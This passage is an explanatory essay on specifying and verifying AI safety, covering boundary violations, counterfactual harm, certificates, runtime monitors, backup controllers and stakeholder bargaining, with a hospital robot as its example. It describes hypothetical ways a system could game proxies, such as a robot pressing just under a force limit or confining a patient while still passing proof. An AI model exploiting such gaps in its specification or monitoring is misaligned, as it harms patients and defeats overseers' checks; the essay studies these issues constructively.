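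Dalrymple also gives the simplified model "operating conditions", outside which it no longer applies. A sound loud enough to damage the ear exceeds them, and presumably so does a lethal dose of arsenic. This suggests an answer to Miyazono's question about how much of a toxin one person may give another. The carbon dioxide in a visitor's breath is well within the normal range, and so is a little ethanol. Miyazono found it hard to think of a single convincing test for such cases, though he allowed that this might reflect his own limits more than the problem. But a range based on what is normal would permit any harmful exposure that had become common enough, such as lead in an old town's water.

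Description error could instead measure how much a dose disrupts the patient and for how long. Suppose the error is one unit whenever the rule fails completely and zero otherwise. Over forty years, a sedative that makes the rule fail completely for eight hours gives an average error of about 0.00002 units, while a poison that kills the patient after ten years gives 0.75. The maximum error is one unit in both cases, so the average is the better measure here, although it hid what the hospital wanted to know about brief intrusions.

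The period over which a specification measures effects also matters. A carcinogen might have no visible effect for twenty years, so a specification that covered only a single hospital stay would treat it as harmless.

### Consent obtained by a lie

The table's entries are the same for an operation the patient wants and one she agrees to because of a lie. Suppose a surgeon who wants the fee tells her that a harmless lump is malignant. The lie reaches her through her ears, as speech normally does, and her decision rule, operating as usual, leads her to sign the form. The rule still describes her after she recovers. By Critch's condition for the paramecia, the surgeon hasn't violated her boundary.

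Dalrymple's criterion gives much the same result because the surgeon exploits a tendency without corrupting it, as does someone who offers a bad trade after an advert. Fraud is also old and well documented, so a model of typical people would include it. Only an unprecedented kind of persuasion would take the model outside its operating conditions.

The decision rule suggests a possible repair. Since the rule is a function, an engineer can replace the surgeon's false statement with a true one and calculate what the patient would have done. If she would have refused, her consent doesn't count. But someone has to determine which statements were false, and the bits entering her ear are neither true nor false until someone interprets them. Someone must also choose what to tell her instead. A full list of rare complications might frighten her out of an operation she needs, and a surgeon could mislead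 her using only true statements.

Dalrymple mentions the writer Mariven's criterion for deception as one approach. Applying it requires modeling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says is "certainly not 100% scientifically accurate". He asks for more work on this and for other kinds of proposals.

A ban on everything that changes what people want would be too strict. Critch has suggested that people cooperate partly by letting others influence their preferences, and that the way cells in an embryo open and close their boundaries might show when people should allow this. If he's right, a specification should permit a friend to talk a patient out of smoking but forbid a superhuman persuader from talking her into an operation. Measuring infiltration can't distinguish the two cases, because neither adds to it.

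One commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* conjectured that a property of the boundary that doesn't refer to anything inside it will most likely either allow an adversary to damage the inside or be so restrictive that it does damage itself. The commenter expected someone to prove a general result of this kind eventually. The guard that blocks surgery does damage by being too restrictive. Critch's decision rule does refer to the inside, so the conjecture doesn't apply to it directly, but the lying surgeon shows that referring to the patient's decisions isn't enough.

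### What a boundary protocol would add

A boundary protocol is a rule for when crossing a boundary is permitted. In his dialogue with Dalrymple, Lakin says Critch hopes, roughly, that if we find the protocol and follow it, all cooperation with other agents will be safe. Dalrymple thought that if Critch's full vision worked out, it would be "strictly superior" to his own use of boundaries.

A protocol that never permits a crossing gives the same protection as bare boundaries, and adding an exception for wanted surgery keeps that protection while allowing the surgery. But a search for high-scoring policies can exploit any exception. If a policy scores better when patients say yes, the search may find the easiest way to get them to say it. The protocol's advantage over bare boundaries therefore depends on whether it can detect bad consent.

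For the operation, a formal protocol would have to specify what counts as consent and what it covers: which surgeon, which tissue, and for how long. The patient must be able to withdraw consent until the anaesthetic takes effect, and consent obtained through fraud or threats must be void. Someone also has to decide on behalf of a patient who arrives in a coma, since treating her silence as refusal would let her die and treating it as agreement would leave her with no protection.

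The protocol can't just let people declare their own boundaries, either. One participant in the same comments warned that you can "get mugged too easily" that way. For example, a patient could stop the robot by announcing that any noise on the ward violates her boundary. The participant thought that people who complain of distractions should usually learn to ignore them, but accepted that society rightly blames whoever sounds an airhorn in someone's ear. A protocol would have to distinguish between these two kinds of case.

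The commenter who made the conjecture thought the central task was to examine a being and derive which interactions it would accept, and compared this to an immune system. They also doubted that anyone could do this without working out what people would want on reflection. Boundaries would then be part of a theory of values, whereas Dalrymple wanted to use them to postpone the need for such a theory.

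In February 2024, Dalrymple said he didn't see how to fill in the mathematical details of boundary protocols. He hoped Critch, perhaps with help from others at the coming workshop, could write down some indications of how to formalize them. After the workshop, a participant who had discussed the idea with Critch noted that Critch hadn't yet written about it online. The account of the April workshop published by the Topos Institute uses the term "boundary protocol" only informally, for the way a party host allows exceptions after telling guests who is invited and when the party ends.

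No formal definition of boundary protocols seems to have appeared since. The posts that link to Critch's definition run to June 2026 and include later work on discovering agents and defining their goals, but none of their titles mentions boundary protocols. For now, a specification would need a separate exception to permit surgery.

### Do such protocols emerge on their own?

Another reason Critch expects that people could agree on a protocol is his hypothesis that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge when fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems form. Respect for boundaries may be what he calls a "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating. Two people who have lost each other in a strange city might both go to the main station because it stands out. Critch thinks living systems with little else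 in common might similarly settle on boundaries, because any of them can recognize causation and the flow of information.

Critch calls this speculation. To prove the theorem he suspects is true, someone would have to define which colonies count as typical, what it means for a protocol to emerge, and how often one must emerge. Nature has examples on both sides, since paramecia exchange DNA by mutual opening but also eat bacteria.

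Critch's human example is the Belmont Report, a 1970s statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects in the United States. He describes the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence and notes that respect for autonomy is one of the most strictly codified principles for how it treats people. Many American universities require researchers to read the report, and Critch says it has legal force in defining when scientists violate human rights.

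The Belmont Report is more useful as a model for a protocol than as evidence that protocols emerge. Its standard for consent includes information, comprehension and voluntariness, which would rule out the lying surgeon. But a government commission wrote it after scandals in which researchers abused their subjects, so the powerful institution did not arrive at the norm unprompted. Scientists also depend on public money and can go to prison. The incentives for two paramecia of similar size to respect each other's boundaries might not apply to an AI system far more capable than people.

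The commenter who had asked about people gradually losing agency thought Critch had the order wrong, and that people first create boundaries because they help with coordination, then start treating them as ends in themselves. The commenter compared this to people who find cars so useful that they never get out of them, and blamed the overuse of boundaries for loneliness. Two people locked in a tiny closet can't keep personal space, so they have to coordinate in some other way. The commenter would therefore ask which boundaries work well for a given situation and goal, instead of taking them as fixed. Another reader replied that what people create in this way aren't boundaries in Critch's sense.

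That reply works for skin, which exists whether or not anyone agrees to respect it. It works less well for the protocols for crossing it, because people have to set those up. A ward with six beds in one room needs different protocols from one with single rooms, even though the patients' bodies are the same.

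## Turning a violation into a bound that can be checked

Even if the hospital knew exactly which crossings count as violations, a verifier couldn't use a rule that the robot must never violate anyone's boundary. A robot that moves among people can't reduce the probability of an accident to zero, so the specification has to state how much risk is acceptable. This requires choosing a yes-or-no test that a computer can apply to any trajectory (a predicate), a baseline to compare it with, a time limit, a probability threshold, and a set of world models in which the bound must hold.

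### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives an example of such a specification. It limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. In slightly simplified notation:

P( ∃v : Harmed(v, controller, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω fixes everything that the world model leaves to chance, which on the ward includes when each patient wakes up and whether someone has spilled water on the floor. The model runs twice with the same ω, once with the controller and once with a controller that does nothing. An ω counts against the system if at least one person v is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of such ω must stay below one in 10,000.

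A boundary specification would replace "Harmed" with "Violated". Since infiltration describes a whole distribution, the modeller needs a separate test for single trajectories. One candidate is whether the robot ever presses on a patient's skin with more than a certain force. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimizes against them (Goodhart's law). A robot looking for the fastest route might injure a patient's skin by leaning on their arm for an hour with a force just under the limit.

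To see what the formula measures, suppose a single random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, determines everything that happens to a patient one night. If the robot does nothing, she gets hurt when U is below 0.02, perhaps in a fall. If the robot is running, it prevents these falls but hurts her by bumping into her when U is between 0.02 and 0.04. Her risk of injury is 2 percent either way. But whenever the robot hurts her, she would have been fine without it, so the counterfactual harm is also 2 percent, which is 200 times ARIA's limit. Now suppose she gets hurt when U is below 0.02 whether or not the robot is running. The injury rates are the same as before, but the counterfactual harm is zero.

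Injury statistics can't distinguish these two robots, even if they come from a randomized trial, because each night happens only once, with the robot or without it. With injury rates of 2 percent, the counterfactual harm could be anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. To get an exact figure, the hospital needs a world model that describes what the same patient would have done on the same night without the robot.

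The formula leaves out some things a hospital would care about. Prevented injuries don't offset new ones, so a robot that prevents 200 falls in 10,000 nights but causes two new ones exceeds the limit. A night with fifty victims counts the same as a night with one. And because "Harmed" is a yes-or-no test, a patient who would have bruised her knee without the robot doesn't count as a victim if the robot kills her.

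### Why doing nothing can be a poor baseline

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a revised version of the thesis, cites work on harm by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and his colleagues. Their examples show that the comparison with doing nothing can give strange results.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone near two camps, one housing refugees and the other housing rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so the drone did no harm under ARIA's formula, although intuitively it harmed them.

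Something similar could happen on the ward if the robot has replaced a porter who used to bring the medicine. A diabetic patient will fall ill if the robot does nothing and she gets no insulin, but also if it brings her ten times the right dose. The overdose doesn't count as counterfactual harm under the formula, because the baseline is a ward with neither a robot nor a porter.

In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle on a motorway. It could alert Bob, the driver, but the alert would give him ten seconds to take over and the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. His injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing, so compared with that alternative, it left him better off. Bob compares the outcome with a different alternative, complaining that if the car had alerted him, he would have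 swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

Over long periods, the baseline has the opposite problem, and almost everything counts as harm. The robot delays a nurse by a minute, which changes who wakes up when. After a few weeks, falls happen to different people on different nights, but no more often. If 2 percent of patients would fall in either case and the two groups are unrelated, then 1.96 percent of patients fall who would not have fallen without the robot. A system that affected the whole economy for decades would change who is hurt in nearly every accident, so it would fail the formula's test even if it made the world no more dangerous.

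### A default instead of a baseline

Beckers and colleagues replace the do-nothing baseline with a default utility, a number for how well off the person would normally be. Dalrymple and colleagues based their candidate definition of harm on this work. Under their definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. In testing for causation, Beckers and colleagues can hold some facts fixed as they actually were. In the drone case, the bomb came first, so the rebels never attacked. If the fact that they never attacked is held fixed, the refugees would have survived without the bomb, so the drone harmed them.

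Beckers and colleagues regard it as a feature of the definition that people can disagree about the default. Suppose a diagnostic program overlooks an operable brain tumour and the patient dies. The family may say that the hospital harmed him by not having a doctor read the scan. The hospital may reply that the program is more accurate than doctors overall, so one should compare his death only with what could have happened under a policy of using the program. The definition shows that they disagree about the default but doesn't settle which default is right.

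In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm is

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is the person's actual utility, u′ is her utility under the alternative, and d is the default. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. Suppose a patient's utility is 1 if she is unhurt, 0.9 with a bruise and 0.6 with a broken wrist, and the default is 1. The robot breaks her wrist. Had it braked late, she would have had a bruise, which gives a harm of 0.3. Had it stayed in the corridor, she would have been unhurt, which gives 0.4, so the harm is 0.4. Unlike ARIA's yes-or-no test, this measure distinguishes a bruise from a death.

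The choice of alternatives can matter a great deal. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a medical example. Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Doctors prefer Treatment 1, although 80 percent of patients survive with either treatment.

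| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. By that comparison, Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms half of the people it kills, because they would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once and count everyone Treatment 2 kills as harmed. Their 16 percent figure for Treatment 1 matches the 20 percent who die multiplied by the 80 percent chance that Treatment 2 would have saved them.

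In an appendix, Richens and colleagues object that this approach finds harm in harmless actions, because any contingency that makes an action look bad can be used. The objection is serious for a safety specification. If the robot is in the corridor when a patient falls out of bed, and it could have reached her in time, it may have harmed her by staying where it was. Staying idle would then no longer guarantee compliance, which was an advantage of prohibitions. If two patients fall at the same moment at opposite ends of the ward, there might be no policy that complies. A lower default could excuse the robot from rescuing people, but someone would have to set it for each kind of situation.

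The programme has kept the simpler comparison. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, still gave an upper bound on harm relative to doing nothing as an example. This comparison is easier to defend for a robot on a single night shift than for Dalrymple's original plan, in which a system might run for decades.

### The time limit and the threshold

ARIA expects most of the claims it wants to certify to have a common form:

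for every θ in Θ, l(θ) ≤ P( B at time t₁ | A at time t₀ ) ≤ u(θ).

On the ward, θ could be an arrangement of beds and Θ the set of all arrangements the hospital uses. A could be that the robot starts the shift at its charging station with working brakes, and B could be that it has violated someone's boundary by six in the morning. The hospital cares mostly about the upper limit u.

Whoever agrees on the threshold has to know how many robots will run and for how long. A threshold of one in 10,000 per night allows about a 3.6 percent chance of a violation per year, if the nights are independent. Even at one in a million per night, a hospital group with a thousand such robots would have a 31 percent chance of at least one violation in a year.

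Shorter periods are easier to verify because fewer things can happen in them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. To catch slow poisons, a hospital could make the predicate cover a longer period than the one in which the robot may act. For example, it could approve one night of operation but count injuries over the following year, though it would then have to model the whole year.

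A threshold also lets the search for policies stop once it is met. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that no pressure to optimize for it remains. If the robot instead had to minimize the risk, it could always lower it a little more by locking patients in their rooms.

### Bounds that hold in every model

Suppose the staff have two models of how patients behave at night and can't rule out either. In the calm model, the robot violates someone's boundary with probability 0.001. In the restless model, in which patients often get up, the probability is 0.008. The hospital's limit is 0.005.

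The average is 0.0045, so a verifier that used it would approve the robot. But if the patients are restless, the risk is 60 percent above the limit. With a credal set, the bound has to hold in both models, so the robot fails. The average also depends on the weight given to each model. The robot would pass with any weight on the restless model up to 57 percent, so a manufacturer could get it approved by arguing for a convenient weight that nobody can check.

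The bound also covers fixed mixtures of the models, because their probabilities lie between 0.001 and 0.008. But it may not cover patients who switch between calm and restless. In the world models of Dalrymple and colleagues, a set of distributions applies at every step, so the worst case can combine the highest violation probabilities from each model. Suppose a night has only two steps, and one model gives violation probabilities of 0.001 and then 0.004, while the other gives 0.004 and then 0.001. Either model alone gives a total of about 0.005, but if the higher probability applies at both steps, the total is about 0.008.

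This makes worst-case guarantees hard to meet, since the verifier may reject a policy because of a combination that never occurs. A commenter on davidad's 2022 post noted that the models still have to include ordinary probabilities. Otherwise, the verifier might have to allow for all the air molecules on the ward rushing into one corner, and no policy would pass.

### A barrier certificate

A proof certificate is evidence that covers every possible night for the robot and that a simple program can check. Even a million simulated nights would leave most possibilities unchecked. Finding a certificate is hard, but an opaque AI system can do it, because a wrong certificate will fail the check. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof.

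ARIA lists several kinds of certificate. One of them, the barrier certificate, is easiest to understand for a system with a single dimension. Suppose the robot drives between two rows of beds, and x is its distance in metres from the middle of the aisle, positive on one side and negative on the other. The beds begin half a metre from the middle. At each step, the controller halves the distance, but bumps in the floor push the robot sideways by up to 0.1 metres:

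x_{t+1} = 0.5 · x_t + w_t, where |w_t| ≤ 0.1.

The robot starts within 0.2 metres of the middle. The proposed barrier is the function B(x) = |x| − 0.2, and a checker has to confirm three things:

- B is zero or negative everywhere the robot might start.
- B is positive everywhere the robot would touch a bed.
- If B is zero or negative now, it is zero or negative at the next step.

The third holds because 0.2/2 + 0.1 = 0.2. The robot therefore never touches a bed, however long it runs, and the checker didn't have to simulate any trajectories.

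Real floors rarely come with a guaranteed largest bump. Suppose instead that the bumps follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one millimetre. Any distance is now possible, though large ones are extremely unlikely, so the certificate has to bound a probability. For this, B must never be negative and must be at least 1 wherever the robot touches a bed. If the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, the probability of touching a bed within n steps is at most B(x₀) + c · n. For a robot that starts exactly in the middle and runs for the 288,000 steps of a night shift, three barriers give very different bounds:

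| Barrier | Largest expected rise per step (c) | Bound for the whole night |
|---|---|---|
| (x/0.5)² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.15 |
| (x/0.5)⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (x/0.5)⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All three bounds are correct, but the one in the top row, 1.15, is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Only the bound in the bottom row proves that the robot meets a limit of one in a million. A safe robot can therefore fail verification just because nobody has found a good enough certificate.

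The same method works with a credal set. If the staff know only that the standard deviation is between one and two millimetres, the checker can use two. The bound in the bottom row then rises by a factor of 64 to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is still well within the limit. The bound holds even if the floor's roughness varies within this range during the night.

### How large a system can be

A ward has many more dimensions than this. Describing the positions and velocities of a robot and two patients on a flat floor takes twelve numbers. If a checker divided the range of each into 100 parts, it would have 10²⁴ combinations to check. Better methods don't check every combination, but they have to exploit some structure in the system, such as parts that barely affect each other.

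One approach is to train a neural network to serve as the barrier. Ammann considers these neural certificates promising where writing a certificate by hand is hopeless. She warns that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. Another approach is to certify the system's parts separately and combine the results. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some AI components have no formal specification. For example, formally specifying what counts as a camera system correctly recognizing a patient is hard.

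Dalrymple's revised thesis also allows weaker evidence from methods whose estimates only approach the right answer as the computer keeps running, provided that these methods also search for worst cases. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers from 0 to 10, and the weakest of these methods are at Level 7. Strong guarantees are at Level 8 and above, where one knows how far off the estimate might still be after a finite time. A hospital that stopped a Level 7 method after a week wouldn't know whether the remaining error exceeded the hospital's limit.

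The successes Ammann describes are mostly in software rather than physical systems. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. This shows that the attackers couldn't take over those components, but it doesn't prove how the helicopter will fly. Ammann writes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, and she hopes AI will change this. She doesn't say how large a physical system can be certified today. After a change of plan in 2025, the programme's applications begin with cybersecurity and are meant to extend to physical systems such as energy grids and medical devices as the tools improve.

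### Where boundary specifications fit

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach guaranteed safe AI. They rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if someone implemented it successfully:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
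| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI systems write and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety properties |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |

A rule that limits the force the ward robot can apply to a patient's skin would be at Level 3. If a neural network identifies which parts of the model are the patient, the specification is at Level 4, and the network's mistakes become mistakes in the specification. If the network fails to recognize a patient under a blanket, the verifier could prove that the robot is safe around everyone else and approve it. Dalrymple's full plan, in which AI systems draft the specification and people review it, would be at Level 5. A hand-written list of prohibitions broad enough to prevent extinction would be at Level 6, and Dalrymple deliberately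 avoids Level 7.

Certificates for simpler properties are common. Dalrymple and colleagues mention guarantees that robots avoid collisions and that drones stay within a safe region. If the region to avoid is a patient's body, a collision certificate covers part of what a boundary specification would require. It can do this without the concepts of viscera or infiltration, but it doesn't cover a device that moves the patient's arm by stimulating her nerves.

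Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from self-driving cars to stabilizing the climate, but none uses a boundary as its predicate. The examples in the three versions of the ARIA thesis refer to harm or injury instead. It is unclear whether anyone has published a certificate for a boundary violation in Critch's sense.

### When the model is wrong

If a wheel comes loose, the proof about the robot between the beds is still valid, but the robot may hit a bed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone. People may also change their behaviour once a system is in use. Drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving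 cars as they get used to them, and patients who learn that the ward robot always stops might start stepping in front of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a fair point against relying on tests alone, which means assuming that future conditions will resemble the tests. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system could rely on a model that no human can read, whereas their approach needs one that people can audit.

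Conservative sets of models help when the modellers know what they are uncertain about. Allowing for bumps of twice the expected size protects the robot on a worn floor, but it doesn't help with a loose wheel if the model has no variable for wheels.

Monitoring while the system runs can catch some of these omissions. Suppose the model assumes that nobody on the ward moves faster than two metres a second, and a child runs past at four. The monitor can detect that this observation contradicts the model, which means the proof no longer applies. Something else then has to take control, because switching the robot off isn't always safe. A robot that is steadying a patient shouldn't suddenly let go, and a self-driving car can't safely lose its controller at speed.

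A backup controller can fill this gap. In one design ARIA describes, a verifier has to approve every action before the main controller takes it. The verifier checks that the backup would still very likely be able to bring the system into a safe state after the action. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and the check at the previous step has already shown that it can recover. If the robot moves at half a metre per second and brakes at one metre per second squared, it stops in half a second and travels 12.5 centimetres. The verifier would permit the next action only if the robot still had at least that much free floor in front of it afterwards, plus the distance a patient might cover towards it in that time, which is 50 centimetres if she walks at one metre per second.

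The backup doesn't have to deliver medicine, so its job is simpler than the main controller's and it may be easier to certify in a wider range of situations. It could also replace "do nothing" as the baseline, since a robot that brakes safely is a more sensible comparison than one whose motors cut out.

But the backup depends on the model too. The 50 centimetres are based on the assumption that nobody walks faster than one metre per second. Monitoring covers only what the robot can observe, so it misses the patient who has fallen behind the curtain. It can also come too late, because the first sign that the model is wrong may be an injury.

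Monitoring and backups also don't correct a bad predicate. Ammann notes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these carefully. If the hospital's predicate covers only contact with the skin, a robot that parks in front of a patient's door and keeps her in her room all night will pass the proof. The monitor won't flag it either, because everything is happening as the model predicted.

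## Combining stakeholders' specifications by bargaining

So far the hospital has had one limit on risk, but patients, nurses and insurers may each want a different one. If the hospital adopts the strictest version of every demand, there may be no policy that meets them all. Suppose the patients accept at most one boundary violation in a million nights, and the verifier can certify this only for speeds up to 0.35 metres per second. The nurses insist that insulin reach any bed within two minutes. If the pharmacy is 60 metres away, the robot has to travel at least 0.5 metres per second.

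Some demands that sound like prohibitions, such as "never leave a patient without insulin", require the robot to act, so it can't satisfy them by staying idle. If everyone's strictest prohibitions together rule out everything except idleness, the robot is of no use to the hospital.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls disagreement about how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but notes that there are accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. Dalrymple's 2022 plan uses bargaining first and a vote afterwards.

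### The bargaining solver

In davidad's plan, stakeholders express their preferences in the language of the world model, so the preferences may have to change when the model does. For example, a rule about "the skin" needs rewriting if the modellers replace a single skin variable with one for each of three layers. The policy search covers various weightings of the preferences, such as one that counts patients' wishes twice as heavily as nurses'.

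The bargaining solver calculates each stakeholder's utility for each policy, a number that measures how much they value its likely results. It then selects a Pareto-optimal bargain, meaning that no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. The bargain may be a lottery between policies. Davidad wants the random numbers to come from a source anyone can verify, such as the public service drand, so that nobody can rig the draw.

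Stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on what will probably happen without it. They use a weighted majority vote, or another procedure that a weighted majority prefers, to decide whether to deploy the policy. A majority can therefore reject the bargain, but a single unhappy stakeholder may not be able to.

Credal sets complicate the calculation because a policy has a different expected utility under each distribution. Suppose policy X is worth 8 to a patient if the ward is calm and 2 if it is restless, while policy Y is worth 2 if the ward is calm and 8 if it is restless. If the solver counts only the worst case, each policy is worth 2. But a coin toss between them has an expected value of 5 in either case. The solver therefore has to evaluate each lottery directly instead of averaging the worst cases of the policies in it.

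### Two ways to choose a bargain

Davidad doesn't say which bargaining solution the solver should use. The two best-known ones come from John Nash and from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky. Suppose three policies have passed the verifier:

| Policy | Utility to patients | Utility to nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast: the robot works alone at full speed | 0 | 5 |
| Slow: the robot works alone at walking pace | 6 | 4.5 |
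| Escorted: a nurse walks beside the robot | 10 | 0 |

The solver can also use lotteries. For example, tossing a coin between the slow and escorted policies gives the patients 8 and the nurses 2.25 on average. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they don't agree. Suppose the management would in that case run the robot as it likes, which each group considers exactly as bad as its least favourite policy. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), with the patients' utility first.

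The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u_patients − d_patients) × (u_nurses − d_nurses).

The slow policy has a Nash product of 6 × 4.5 = 27, compared with 18 for the coin toss. No lottery has a higher product than 27, so the Nash solution is the slow policy, at (6, 4.5).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the most each party could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. The maximum gain is 10 for the patients and 5 for the nurses. The solution then gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum gain, with that fraction as large as possible. Here it is about 69 percent, so the patients get 6.92 and the nurses 3.46. The solver would choose the slow policy with probability 10/13 and the escorted one with probability 3/13.

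Both solutions are Pareto-optimal, treat the parties symmetrically, and stay the same if someone multiplies a party's utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them. They differ in one further axiom.

Nash requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options must not change the result if the chosen outcome is still available. Kalai–Smorodinsky violates this. Suppose the hospital can provide an escort with probability at most one half. The original Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain, (6.92, 3.46), is still available, but the patients' best possible result falls from 10 to 8, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (6.43, 4.02), while the Nash solution does not change.

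Kalai and Smorodinsky require monotonicity instead. Roughly, if new options let the nurses get at least as much as before at every level of the patients' utility, and the patients' maximum stays the same, the nurses must not end up with less. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose engineers develop a padded robot worth 10 to the patients and 3 to the nurses. The Nash solution becomes a lottery worth 9 to the patients and 3.375 to the nurses, so the nurses lose more than a point even though the robot only widened their options. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the nurses' utility rises from 3.46 to 3.86.

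Either weakness could matter in davidad's plan. Under the Nash solution, a group that expects to lose from new policies has a reason to stop the search early, since the search keeps producing them. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, whoever chooses which options to consider can shift the result by adding or removing extreme options that the solver would rarely or never use.

### A safe place to walk away to

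Both solutions require a disagreement point, and Critch argues that utility theory doesn't supply one. A utility function has no natural zero, because adding a constant to it leaves the preferences unchanged. Game theory doesn't determine one either, because theorems show that a very large range of outcomes can be stable when players meet repeatedly or can make commitments.

What people get outside a negotiation can also depend on how they behave during it. In Critch's example, if someone makes an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation, you might have them arrested instead of just going home. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953, three years after proposing his solution. Critch concludes that a constant disagreement point makes sense only if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people that protection is their home, and norms such as "mind your own business"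 let them go there and do their own thing.

To find a disagreement point, Critch therefore asks what protections already exist:

1. Is there a physically identifiable boundary around each party, and is it strong?
2. If not, is there a social convention that protects the boundary?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which party they would be?

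Suppose patients on the ward gain the right to keep the robot outside the curtain around their bed, whatever happens in the talks. This right is worth 4 to them and nothing to the nurses, so the disagreement point becomes (4, 0).

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (6, 4.5) | (6.92, 3.46) |
| (4, 0) | (7, 3.375) | (7.55, 2.76) |

The Nash solution now uses an escort one night in four. The slow policy already gave the patients more than 4, so a rule that only forbade bargains worth less than 4 to them would have changed nothing. The curtain helps them because it raises what they get if no bargain is reached. A specification must therefore state whether a boundary limits the permitted policies, sets the disagreement point, or does both.

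This also gives people a reason to claim boundaries they don't have. In the example, if the patients' guarantee is worth g, with g between 2 and 10, the Nash solution gives them (10 + g)/2, so each extra point of guarantee gets them another half point in the bargain. One commenter on Critch's post asked how his theory would identify spurious boundaries, such as most software patents or national borders that don't match what the people living there want. Another joked about someone "setting a boundary" by claiming a whole country. Critch requires boundaries to have a physical layer, which limits such claims for skin, but the curtain stops the robot only by convention.

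Another commenter thought no disagreement point could be acceptable to almost everyone. The commenter imagined a man whose morality demands that heretics suffer. He would reject any disagreement point at which an AI leaves heretics in peace, and the heretics would reject any other. Having both sides imagine that they don't know which side they will be on wouldn't help, because the man's view is moral rather than selfish.

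This is a serious problem for Critch's third question, which depends on hypothetical agreement. It is less serious for the first two, because a wall can protect someone even if the neighbours disapprove of it. But if people are choosing the disagreement point for a new and very powerful AI system, no existing wall is likely to be strong enough, and they may have to rely on the third question.

### Threats

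Suppose the right to the curtain is not enforced. The nurses threaten to send the robot behind the curtains if the talks fail, although they would lose half a point from the resulting complaints. If the patients believe this, the disagreement point moves from (4, 0) to (0, −0.5), and the Nash solution moves from (7, 3.375) back to (6, 4.5). The nurses gain 1.125 points without having to carry out the threat.

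If a lock on the robot enforced the curtain, this threat would be impossible. But the nurses could still threaten to answer the call bell more slowly, which might lower the patients' fallback just as much. That wouldn't violate a boundary, because Dalrymple's criterion doesn't count failing to help someone as a violation. Protecting boundaries therefore determines only part of the disagreement point, and the hospital would need other rules, such as a minimum level of care, to determine the rest.

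Critch mentions the "coco" (cooperative–competitive) solution of Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, which doesn't assume a fixed disagreement point. It requires that the parties can pay each other, and that a point of utility is worth the same amount of money to each of them. They choose the policy with the largest total and split this total equally. Then the party that would have the advantage in open conflict receives half of that advantage from the other. The slow policy has the largest total, 10.5. Without the threat, the patients' advantage in a conflict is 4, so they get 5.25 + 2 = 7.25 and the nurses get 3.25. With the threat, the advantage is 0.5, so the patients get 5.5 and the nurses 5. The coco solution therefore still allows the threat to move 1.75 from the patients to the nurses.

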